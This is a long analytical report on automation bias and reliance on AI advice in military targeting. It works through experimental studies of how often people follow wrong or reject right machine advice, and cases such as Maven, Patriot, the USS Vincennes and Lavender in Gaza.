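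The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. Some of the 153 strikes probably had no help from Maven, since the special forces in Somalia disconnected the first version. The models were also poor by today's standards. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts the first generation's accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, though these figures are not specific to Somalia. The results are therefore little evidence of how well Maven works in 2026.

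Even the number of deaths is disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, maintained that hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). The command's figures would leave almost nothing to compare. Airwars draws on reports from local communities, which are probably closer to the truth. But heavier bombing may also attract more reporters, which would raise the count even if each strike did no more harm.

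None of this undermines the investigation's main conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion matters because supporters claim such a benefit. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". But the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either, because civilian deaths might have risen further under the looser rules without it. The Intercept accepts that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

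The investigation did establish that role in a strike in Syria. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men who were driving their friend Barakat home from work at an olive press, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

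If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and did so faster than people did. The mistake was in deciding who was inside and whether they were a threat. Faster detection helps with that decision only if the commander spends the extra time on it.

A study of Maven's newer versions in Somalia would also be harder because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in the country in 2026 by 3 December.

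## How often do people follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

Experiments can measure how often software turns a right judgement into a wrong one, which wartime records cannot do because they rarely show what an officer thought before seeing the software's recommendation. In the most direct military experiment so far, West Point cadets followed an AI system's wrong advice about 8% of the time, and comparable civilians about 18%. How often people reject right advice is much less certain, because the published figure probably includes many people who had the right answer all along.

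### What an experiment has to record

Suppose software labels a vehicle as a launcher and an officer approves the label. A log of the approval would not show whether the officer already thought it was a launcher, or thought it was a milk tanker and deferred to the software. To find out, researchers ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and then ask for a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured what people did with AI advice, and 20 of them used this method.

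The informative cases are those in which the person and the machine disagree, and two rates describe how people use advice in them. When the person starts with the right answer and the machine gives a wrong one, let *a* be the share of cases in which the person switches to the machine's answer. When the person starts with a wrong answer and the machine gives the right one, let *b* be the share in which the person rejects the machine's answer. Researchers often report 1 − *a*, called "relative self-reliance", and 1 − *b*, called "relative AI reliance".

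The rate at which people agree with software doesn't show how often they follow wrong advice or reject right advice. An officer who agrees with the software 95% of the time may be deferring to it, or may just be good at the same job. Either could be true of the officer who told Manson about clicking "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used the two-step method with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had only seven or ten seconds to look and part of the aircraft was hard to see. After each initial answer, a "team member" usually recommended an answer, and participants could then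 change theirs.

Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that, when the adviser was an AI, people with a moderate amount of experience with AI were the most likely to change their answer. Their chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least experience and 16% for those with the most. The study measured experience by asking what people knew about AI, had heard about it and had used. Horowitz and Kahn see the pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding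 of it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with slight experience trust it too much, and experienced people know when to doubt it.

The pattern fits that theory, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The advice was right about half the time, so some people who changed their answers went from wrong to right. The drop to 16% could reflect better judgement or just more stubbornness.

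A stricter analysis in the appendix helps to separate the two by counting only changes that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about half of these changes for those with little experience of AI and nearly 70% for those with a lot. Roughly half would be expected from people who could not tell good advice from bad. Experience therefore seems to go with better judgement about advice, at least in this group. But Horowitz and Kahn could not assign experience at random, and the sample included few real experts, with only 25 people answering both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

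Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers on an AI's advice. Those who had identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five. That is sensible, since people who have just learned that they are bad at something have good reason to take advice. The average participant got 2.65 of the five right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

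### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted mistakes only when the advice came from the AI, and only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the wings and tail against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
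|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are mistakes as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. The higher figures come from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, experience with AI and attitudes to it. Simple division gives nearly the same results. Half of the 516 rounds behind the 3.9% figure is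 258, and 20 mistakes in 258 rounds is 7.8%. For the civilians, 143 mistakes in 796 rounds is 18.0%.

The higher pair is more useful to a commander who wants to know what will happen when the software is wrong. The margins of error run from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians. Because they do not overlap, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets made only 20 mistakes.

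Neither pair of figures measures the rate *a*, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it. If first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as those in practice, *a* would be about 10% for the cadets and 35% for the civilians.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The civilians barely responded to either description. These rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which gives the cadets' overall rate of changing answers as 6.5% in the text but 14% in a summary table, and the civilians' rate as 11.6% in the text but 23% in the table. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, though the cadets' rate is well below the civilians' in both places.

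### Did nearly half of them reject right advice?

The published totals do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that cadets and civilians both rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, or their conclusion that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

The researchers write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 1,592 for civilians almost certainly covers every easy round with AI advice. The 702 civilians each had five easy rounds, and the AI gave advice in four-ninths of them on average, or about 1,560 rounds. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time at random, the AI should have contradicted the first answer in only about 780 of those rounds, however skilled the participants were. The cadets' total of 516 is also close to the 524 expected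 for all easy rounds with advice.

If so, about 796 of the civilians' rounds had right advice, and Kahn and colleagues counted 718 of these, or 90%, as aversion. For the cadets the share is 89%. These shares seem too high to include only people who rejected right advice. The count probably includes everyone who received right advice and kept their answer, even if that answer was already right. A cadet who answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms.

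The practice scores allow a rough correction. If 23% of the cadets' first answers were wrong, right advice could have corrected about 59 answers. The totals imply that the cadets corrected 29, so they refused right advice about half the time. The civilians could have corrected about 382 answers and corrected 78, so they refused it about 80% of the time. These estimates of *b* are weak, especially the cadets' estimate, which would shift by about 15 percentage points with ten more or fewer rounds of right advice. Still, they suggest that people often refuse good advice, and that the cadets may have been better than the civilians on this measure too. To confirm this, Kahn and colleagues would have to publish the results by first answer. They acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the AI.

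### Is it the training?

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice remains after this check, but its cause is unclear. The cadets were much better at the task. Civilians who scored 52% in untimed practice were close to guessing, and some may not have understood the instructions or tried very hard. Someone who is guessing can reasonably take the advice of a thoroughly tested algorithm. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but practice on five aircraft is a crude test of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference.

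Timing is another problem, because the civilians answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person would still know little about AI. Yet they suggest that familiarity with AI helps to explain the cadets' results, and they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity comes from those three years. If familiarity matters, civilians surveyed in 2025 might have answered differently. However, the model showed no significant link between experience with AI and following wrong advice once it accounted for which group people belonged to.

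The cadets' mixed views of AI might have made them careful. More cadets than civilians found AI exciting, but the cadets were also more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because nobody gave training to some cadets and withheld it from others. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The participants were also volunteers. Of the 529 cadets the course director emailed, 236 took part, and they earned a small amount of course credit.

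The experiment measured only commission errors. Kahn and colleagues could not test for omission errors because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the 8% figure does not indicate how often omission errors happen.

### Soldiers and senior officers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. The team built a close replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect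 of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because it shows only which adviser soldiers prefer, and they could trust both too much. Reluctance to approve strikes is not necessarily a mistaken aversion to the software's advice. If the software gives little information about a building and forty families may be inside, refusing is probably right. The effect of added detail could be good or bad, depending on whether the detail helped people spot errors or only made the recommendation more persuasive.

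*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The armed forces draw their generals and admirals from these colleges' students. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians it killed, and who regulated it.

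On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Average trust was 0.47 at the highest number of deaths, 0.31 lower than when there were almost none. Regulation increased trust, with no clear difference between American and international rules. The officers did not trust a system more because China or Russia had adopted it.

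These officers did not trust the technology uncritically, but Lushenko measured what they said about trust, not whether they followed advice. The scenarios also told them how many people the technology had killed, which an officer looking at a recommendation cannot know. Lushenko's subject is advice to strategic leaders, but the scenarios describe a technology that troops use in battle. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he presents the same survey as evidence about the battlefield and says it covered nearly 100 officers, who do not represent the whole force. He later surveyed nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This fits poorly with the picture of careful West Point cadets, though stated willingness and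 actual behaviour can differ.

Some people may ignore an AI system's data altogether, although most researchers in the field assume that people give it at least some weight. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports this finding from realistic simulations in which researchers recorded participants' decisions about lethal force.

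### What makes wrong advice more persuasive

Most of the wider evidence comes from medicine and aviation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown to them. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's incorrect one. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

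These rates are similar to the 3.9% and 9.0% for the cadets and civilians, but they depend partly on how often the machine was wrong. The advice about aircraft was wrong half the time. If a medical system is wrong in only 20% of cases, a rate of 7% means it misleads doctors in about a third of the cases it gets wrong.

When people estimate a number rather than choose between two answers, researchers measure how much they follow a machine's advice using the weight of advice. This is the distance a person moves towards the machine's figure, divided by the distance between the person's first estimate and the machine's. If an officer thinks the water at the quay is 8 metres deep, the software gives 12 and the officer settles on 9, the weight is 1/4. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and family doctors in one study of cancer risk moved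 about 54%.

Reviewers have found several conditions that make over-reliance more likely:

- **Workload.** A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, covered aviation, medicine and the military. People were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to attend to.
- **Inexperience.** Less experienced doctors more often changed a diagnosis when software disagreed. In the pathology experiment, experience and confidence in one's own unaided judgement went with less reliance on the AI.
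- **Mental shortcuts.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a preference for them a strong predictor of automation bias, and adds that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.
- **Difficulty of checking.** People may over-rely on a system even when they have only one task, if its output is complicated to verify.

Studies differ on whether people rely on machines more or less when they are rushed. In the pathology experiment, experts under time pressure were misled no more often than without it, but their mistakes were larger. Hurried officers therefore won't necessarily accept a machine's advice.

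High accuracy can also increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

More accurate software can still be the better choice when its users catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one system is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and its users accept 20% of its mistakes, so 20 get through. If a better system is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases and its complacent users accept 60% of its mistakes, six get through. The number of decisions may matter more than the error rate or the acceptance rate. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If 5% of the targets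 were wrong and officers approved a fifth of those, the human process would lead to one mistaken approval a year and the AI system to about 180.

The research has a serious gap for military purposes. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Their review also found that people without expertise rely on AI more as a task becomes harder, so results from novices may overstate how much specialists would defer to it.

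### When advice makes a decision better

The rates *a* and *b* make it possible to work out whether a person with a machine will do better than either alone. Take a choice between two answers, such as "launcher" or "not a launcher", and assume that people keep their answer when the machine agrees with it. There are four cases. If both are right, the final answer is right, and if both are wrong, it is wrong. If only the machine is right, the final answer is right when the person accepts the advice, which has probability 1 − *b*. If only the person is right, it is right when the person holds firm, which has probability 1 − *a*. Therefore:

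Team accuracy = P(both right) + P(only machine right) × (1 − *b*) + P(only human right) × (1 − *a*)

In an invented example, an officer is right 75% of the time and the software 90%, and their mistakes are independent of each other. The officer gives in to wrong advice 20% of the time (*a* = 0.20) and refuses right advice 45% of the time (*b* = 0.45). For every 1,000 vehicles:

| Who is right at first | Vehicles | Final answers that are right |
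|---|---|---|
| Both | 675 | 675 |
| Only the software | 225 | 124 |
| Only the officer | 75 | 60 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 859 |

The team is right about 86% of the time, which is 11 percentage points better than the officer alone and 4 points worse than the software alone.

Advice helps the officer if it corrects more answers than it spoils, which happens when P(only machine right) × (1 − *b*) is greater than P(only human right) × *a*. Here it corrects 124 answers and spoils 15. To be more accurate than the software alone, the officer has to overrule it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. This officer overrules it 60 times when it is wrong and 101 times when it is right, and so is less accurate than the software.

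In this example, even with no automation bias (*a* = 0), the team would be right 87% of the time, still below the software's 90%. Reducing *b* to 0.20 would raise the team's accuracy to almost 92%. Reducing *a* matters more when the software is less accurate. If the software were right only 60% of the time, the same officer would reach 77%, slightly better than working alone. But if the officer followed wrong advice 40% of the time, accuracy would fall to 71%, and the officer would do better without the software.

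An officer and software working as a team cannot be more accurate than the better of the two just because the officer trusts the software more or less in general. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and the officer 75%, and the officer follows the software in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right. The team's accuracy is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75%, or 84%, and any other percentage also gives a result between 75% and 90%. To do better than 90%, the officer has to recognise which advice is wrong, for example by knowing that the software miscounts in fog.

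The West Point figures show the same effect with bad advice. If the totals mean what they appear to, civilians given AI advice that was right half the time changed about 78 wrong answers to right ones and 143 right answers to wrong ones, which lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points. Cadets changed about 29 wrong answers to right ones and 20 right answers to wrong ones, a gain too small to distinguish from no change.

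The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but in war some are worse than others. Missing a launcher may lead to the loss of a ship, while mistaking a milk tanker for a launcher may kill its driver. A staff could reasonably accept lower overall accuracy to make fewer of the worse mistakes. The 90% accuracy also has to hold where the officer is using the software.

### When both rely on the same record

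In the example, the officer and the software made unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that all 100 of the software's mistakes come from false entries in a database, and that the officer consults the same database. The officer is now wrong in those 100 cases and in 150 others. Each is as accurate as before, but the officer is no longer right in any case where the software is wrong.

The team's accuracy falls to about 83%, and the officer catches none of the software's mistakes because the two always agree when the software is wrong. When their mistakes were independent, the officer disagreed with the software in 75 of the 100 cases where it was wrong, and so had a chance to stop those mistakes. Reducing *a* does not help, because an officer can resist wrong advice only after noticing a reason to doubt it.

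Agreement also becomes more common and less informative. When the mistakes were independent, the officer and the software agreed on 700 vehicles and were right on 96% of them. With the shared database, they agree on 850 and are right on 88%. A commander who takes their agreement as confirmation will be more confident, even though that agreement is now weaker evidence.

In the easy rounds of the aircraft experiment, participants had their own evidence because they could look at the wings and tail. An officer reviewing the warehouse near the port may have nothing comparable. The software lists the warehouse as a rocket store because of an entry from 2019, and an officer who opens the file to check finds only the same entry. A photograph taken that morning or the aid agency's list of shelters could reveal the mistake.

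## Why do trained people defer to a machine, and when do they wrongly ignore one?

Trained people usually defer to a machine because of their working conditions. They may have no time to check its output, they may have seen it be right many times, or their orders may treat its output as correct unless someone objects. The best-known case of a crew wrongly ignoring a machine is the USS Vincennes, but that crew may have misread the machine rather than distrusted it.

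The West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, could look at the aircraft for themselves, and nobody would die if they got it wrong. Accidents and wars show what happens without those advantages, but they are harder to interpret because several causes usually operate at once and nobody can rerun the event with one of them removed.

### The Patriot batteries

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. According to Breaking Defense, these shootdowns accounted for two of only 11 Patriot launches.

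Trained people defer to a machine partly because they have little time to decide. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot crews facing ballistic missiles for this reason. In that mode, the system fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how this guidance, rote training and Patriot's reputation combined to lead crews to trust the system "without question".

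But some of the 2003 incidents happened in semi-automatic mode, in which the system identifies and ranks threats and a person orders the launch. In those cases, a person ordered a launch against a radar track the system had misidentified.

A long run of correct outputs had probably made that easier. Patriot came out of the 1991 Gulf War with a good reputation, although it had also failed there. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, describes how the system tracked missiles less precisely when crews ran it for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not hurry to install it because they did not expect anyone to leave the computer running for so long.

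Civilians also become less attentive when a machine works well. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and grew so comfortable with it that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. A few weeks later, a driver who was watching a film died in the first fatal American accident involving Autopilot.

By 2003 the mix of missiles and aircraft over Iraq had also changed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites official figures of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. If the system detected all nine missiles and mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a threat, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned to fire promptly when most alarms were real would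 be badly prepared for that share of false alarms.

Training might have helped crews notice the difference, but critics found that the Army drilled them in set responses and gave them little practice in judgement. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew does not know enough to refuse a launch. The second shootdown supports this, because it happened after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control.

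The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission. According to Brookings, the speed of automated action alone was probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado, though other systems might have prevented it. If so, automation bias explains less of that case than people often assume.

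### The Navy's approach and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's AEGIS system does much the same job as Patriot and has similar modes, including one that fires without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and the Navy used the two systems.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal way of fighting | Automatic engagement by default | Several qualified sailors identify each radar track, even if the system is in an autonomous mode |
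| Training | Rote drills | Warnings that parts of the system may fail |
| Best-known failure | Crews fired on allied aircraft that the system had misidentified | A crew fired on an airliner that the system had correctly identified |

Because the machines are so alike, the comparison suggests that an organisation's habits affect how far people rely on a machine. But it covers only a few accidents, in different wars, on land and at sea. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so the Navy may have become more wary because of that accident. Wariness also does not always protect civilians. Under the manual, if an aircraft does not answer the identification equipment and time is short, sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

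In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The Vincennes's AEGIS combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship fired, killing nearly 300 people.

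Kahn's later paper on the West Point cadets says the crew rejected the system's output. The CSET study says more cautiously that they "did not seem to recognize" it. The difference affects the remedy. If the crew saw the correct reading and disbelieved it, they showed algorithm aversion and needed more trust in AEGIS. But if someone misread the display, or read it correctly and reported it wrongly, more trust would not have helped. *Machine Failing* supports a third explanation, tracing both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot accidents to how the military bought and developed the software.

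The crew's expectations probably contributed too. People who expect an attack can easily hear "descending" when a colleague is unsure, and they know that delay may be dangerous.

People can also miss a correct warning when other alarms are going off. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, the cockpit computer was warning the pilots that the aircraft had stalled. To explain why they missed this, Kahn and colleagues point to a flurry of other alerts, which made it very hard to see what was happening.

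A poor record gives people a better reason to ignore a machine. The special forces in Somalia who disconnected the first version of Maven were probably right to do so, but ignoring a much better version years later because of that experience would be a mistake.

### Blame

Officers also have reason to consider the blame they could face. Suppose an officer puts the probability that the software is wrong at *p*. Overriding it brings blame *O* if the software was right, and accepting it brings blame *A* if the software was wrong. An officer who only wants to avoid blame will override when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*O*, or equivalently when *p* > *O* / (*O* + *A*).

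If wrongly overriding the software and wrongly approving a strike bring equal blame, the officer overrides when the software seems more likely to be wrong than right. If wrongly overriding brings four times as much blame, the officer has to be more than 80% sure that the software is wrong. An officer who is 70% sure that the warehouse is a shelter will then approve the strike, even without automation bias.

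Organisations influence these penalties. The Navy's training makes the sailors on watch responsible for their decisions. In Israel's signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, commanders removed several leaders whom they considered resistant to AI, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. In a civilian case that Kahn and colleagues describe, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches, apparently because it was easier to suspect them of theft than to doubt the system.

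These cases show that contradicting a machine can have serious consequences. They do not show that any officer approved a strike out of fear of blame, and few people would admit to doing so. There is therefore less direct evidence for fear of blame as a cause than for time pressure or a machine's good record.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli program that estimates how likely a Palestinian in Gaza is to belong to a militant group. According to the *Post*'s sources, being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phone numbers often could raise a person's score.

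*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, revealed the system through interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence. The system marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for everyone it marked, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

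The *Post*'s investigation in the NZ Herald partly confirms this. It found that checks on AI recommendations took from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was probably not the norm everywhere. But its sources said that the army had reduced the human intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any.

Checking a name took much more work than accepting it. One officer quoted by Common Dreams did not think junior suspects were worth the "manpower and time". The *Post* puts the staff of the army's target centre at about 300 soldiers. At 20 seconds a name, they could get through 37,000 names in about 40 minutes. At an hour a name they would need ten 12-hour days, and at five hours a name about 51. They had other targets to check as well, so the real times would be longer. But the war had lasted 14 months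 when the *Post* published its findings, so the army could have spent an hour on each person if it had been willing to strike more slowly.

The Israeli military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), rejects this account. Its fullest recent reply concerns the documentary *‘NAZA’*, which Abraham and Szor (2026) describe as based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the military as saying that AI has "never independently selected targets". The military called Lavender a database that assists analysts and said that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets. In an earlier statement, it said that an operational commander makes the final decision after hearing from several kinds of specialist.

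The two sides agree that a person approved the strikes but disagree about how much that person checked. The military's denial that AI chose targets "independently" does not settle this, and neither do its rules, since officers can break them or rush through them. Its better argument is that the interviewees saw only the early, intelligence stages. Later planners may have caught mistakes that these officers never heard about.

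However, the *Post*'s sources said that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, which would make later checks less effective. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, sees this as a general danger. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always hidden where their data came from, but AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing. The 20-second figure for officers in Gaza rests on anonymous testimony. Logs of each approval could show how long they really took.

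### A mistake by the operator or a decision by the organisation

Automation bias is a misjudgement by the person using the machine, but an organisation can also knowingly accept output that is often wrong. In both cases, an observer sees only an officer approving a target.

*Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, quotes an Israeli soldier whose comment sounds like automation bias: "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism". But the officer who thought junior suspects were not worth checking may not have overestimated the machine's accuracy. Teaching that officer about Lavender's 10% error rate would change nothing, because the army already knew the rate and had accepted it.

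Commanders also choose the score threshold for putting a person on the list. An opinion column in The National (2024) repeats the allegation that the army lowered this threshold when it wanted more targets. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that officials relaxed the criteria for killing people in their homes and accepted more civilian deaths in each strike. Both articles draw on the original Lavender investigation, so neither independently confirms it. The military denies ever automatically approving strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

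*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that human involvement may matter most when someone sets this threshold. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a strict threshold puts 10,000 people on a list, 5% of them by mistake, and a loose one puts 30,000 on it, 20% by mistake. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes, 250 wrongly marked people remain on the strict list and 3,000 on the loose one. Even if reviewers of the loose list caught 80% of the mistakes, 1,200 would remain, almost five times as many as on the strict list with half caught.

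Political pressure can push commanders towards the loose list. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" In Ben Daniel's view, leaders had already chosen destruction on a huge scale, and AI supplied the means. Abraham and Szor likewise say their film is about orders and policies, not departures from them. If they are right, automation bias explains little of the harm in Gaza.

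RUSI gives a more mixed explanation, in which automation bias, target quotas and fatigue all contribute to hurried reviews. This explanation seems more likely for individual reviews, since a tired officer with a quota may also come to trust the machine, although that officer does not decide how many targets the army wants.

Training and clearer displays can help an operator who misjudges a machine, but only a commander or a politician can remove a quota or raise a threshold. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) places the main problem in design and argues that armed forces can do little to improve oversight once a system is in service. But the Army ran Patriot very differently from how the Navy ran AEGIS, a similar machine, which suggests that armed forces can do more than that.

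### Skill lost through disuse

The causes so far affect a single decision. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry about what happens over a career. They start from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought good commanders had *coup d'œil*, the ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Talent helps, but officers develop this ability mainly by making their own judgements repeatedly. If software recommends an answer every time, they get less practice, become worse at noticing when the software is wrong, and defer to it more.

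By this argument, a captain who spends ten years editing the software's plans could become a general without ever having worked out alone why a blocked quay ruins a landing.

The argument is plausible, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat give stronger evidence that people defer to software than that their skills decline as a result. They cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. That is far above the rates for the cadets and civilians who judged aircraft, so deference probably depends heavily on the task. The research also doesn't show that people's skills decline. To measure that, researchers would have to test officers without the software before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with officers who never had it.

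Aviation offers some evidence. After the loss of Flight 447, critics worried that Airbus's automation protected pilots so well that it was eroding their skills. Kahn and colleagues note that automation has made flying much safer but has given pilots less practice with the difficult situations in which they have to take over. However, one crash is not enough to tell whether pilots failed because they had lost skills or because the alerts confused them. Automation had also made stalls rare, so the pilots may never have learned to handle them. For armed forces, never learning a skill is at least as worrying as losing it, because the problem would affect every officer who trains with the software from the start.

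An organisation can lose skill faster than any individual does, because when it cuts specialists, it loses their skills at once. The *Post* reported that Unit 8200 cut its Arabic specialists while engineers and other technical staff rose to 60% of the workforce, twice the share of a decade earlier. An audit then found that some of its language software failed to recognise important slang. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and one system could not distinguish this from references to the fruit.

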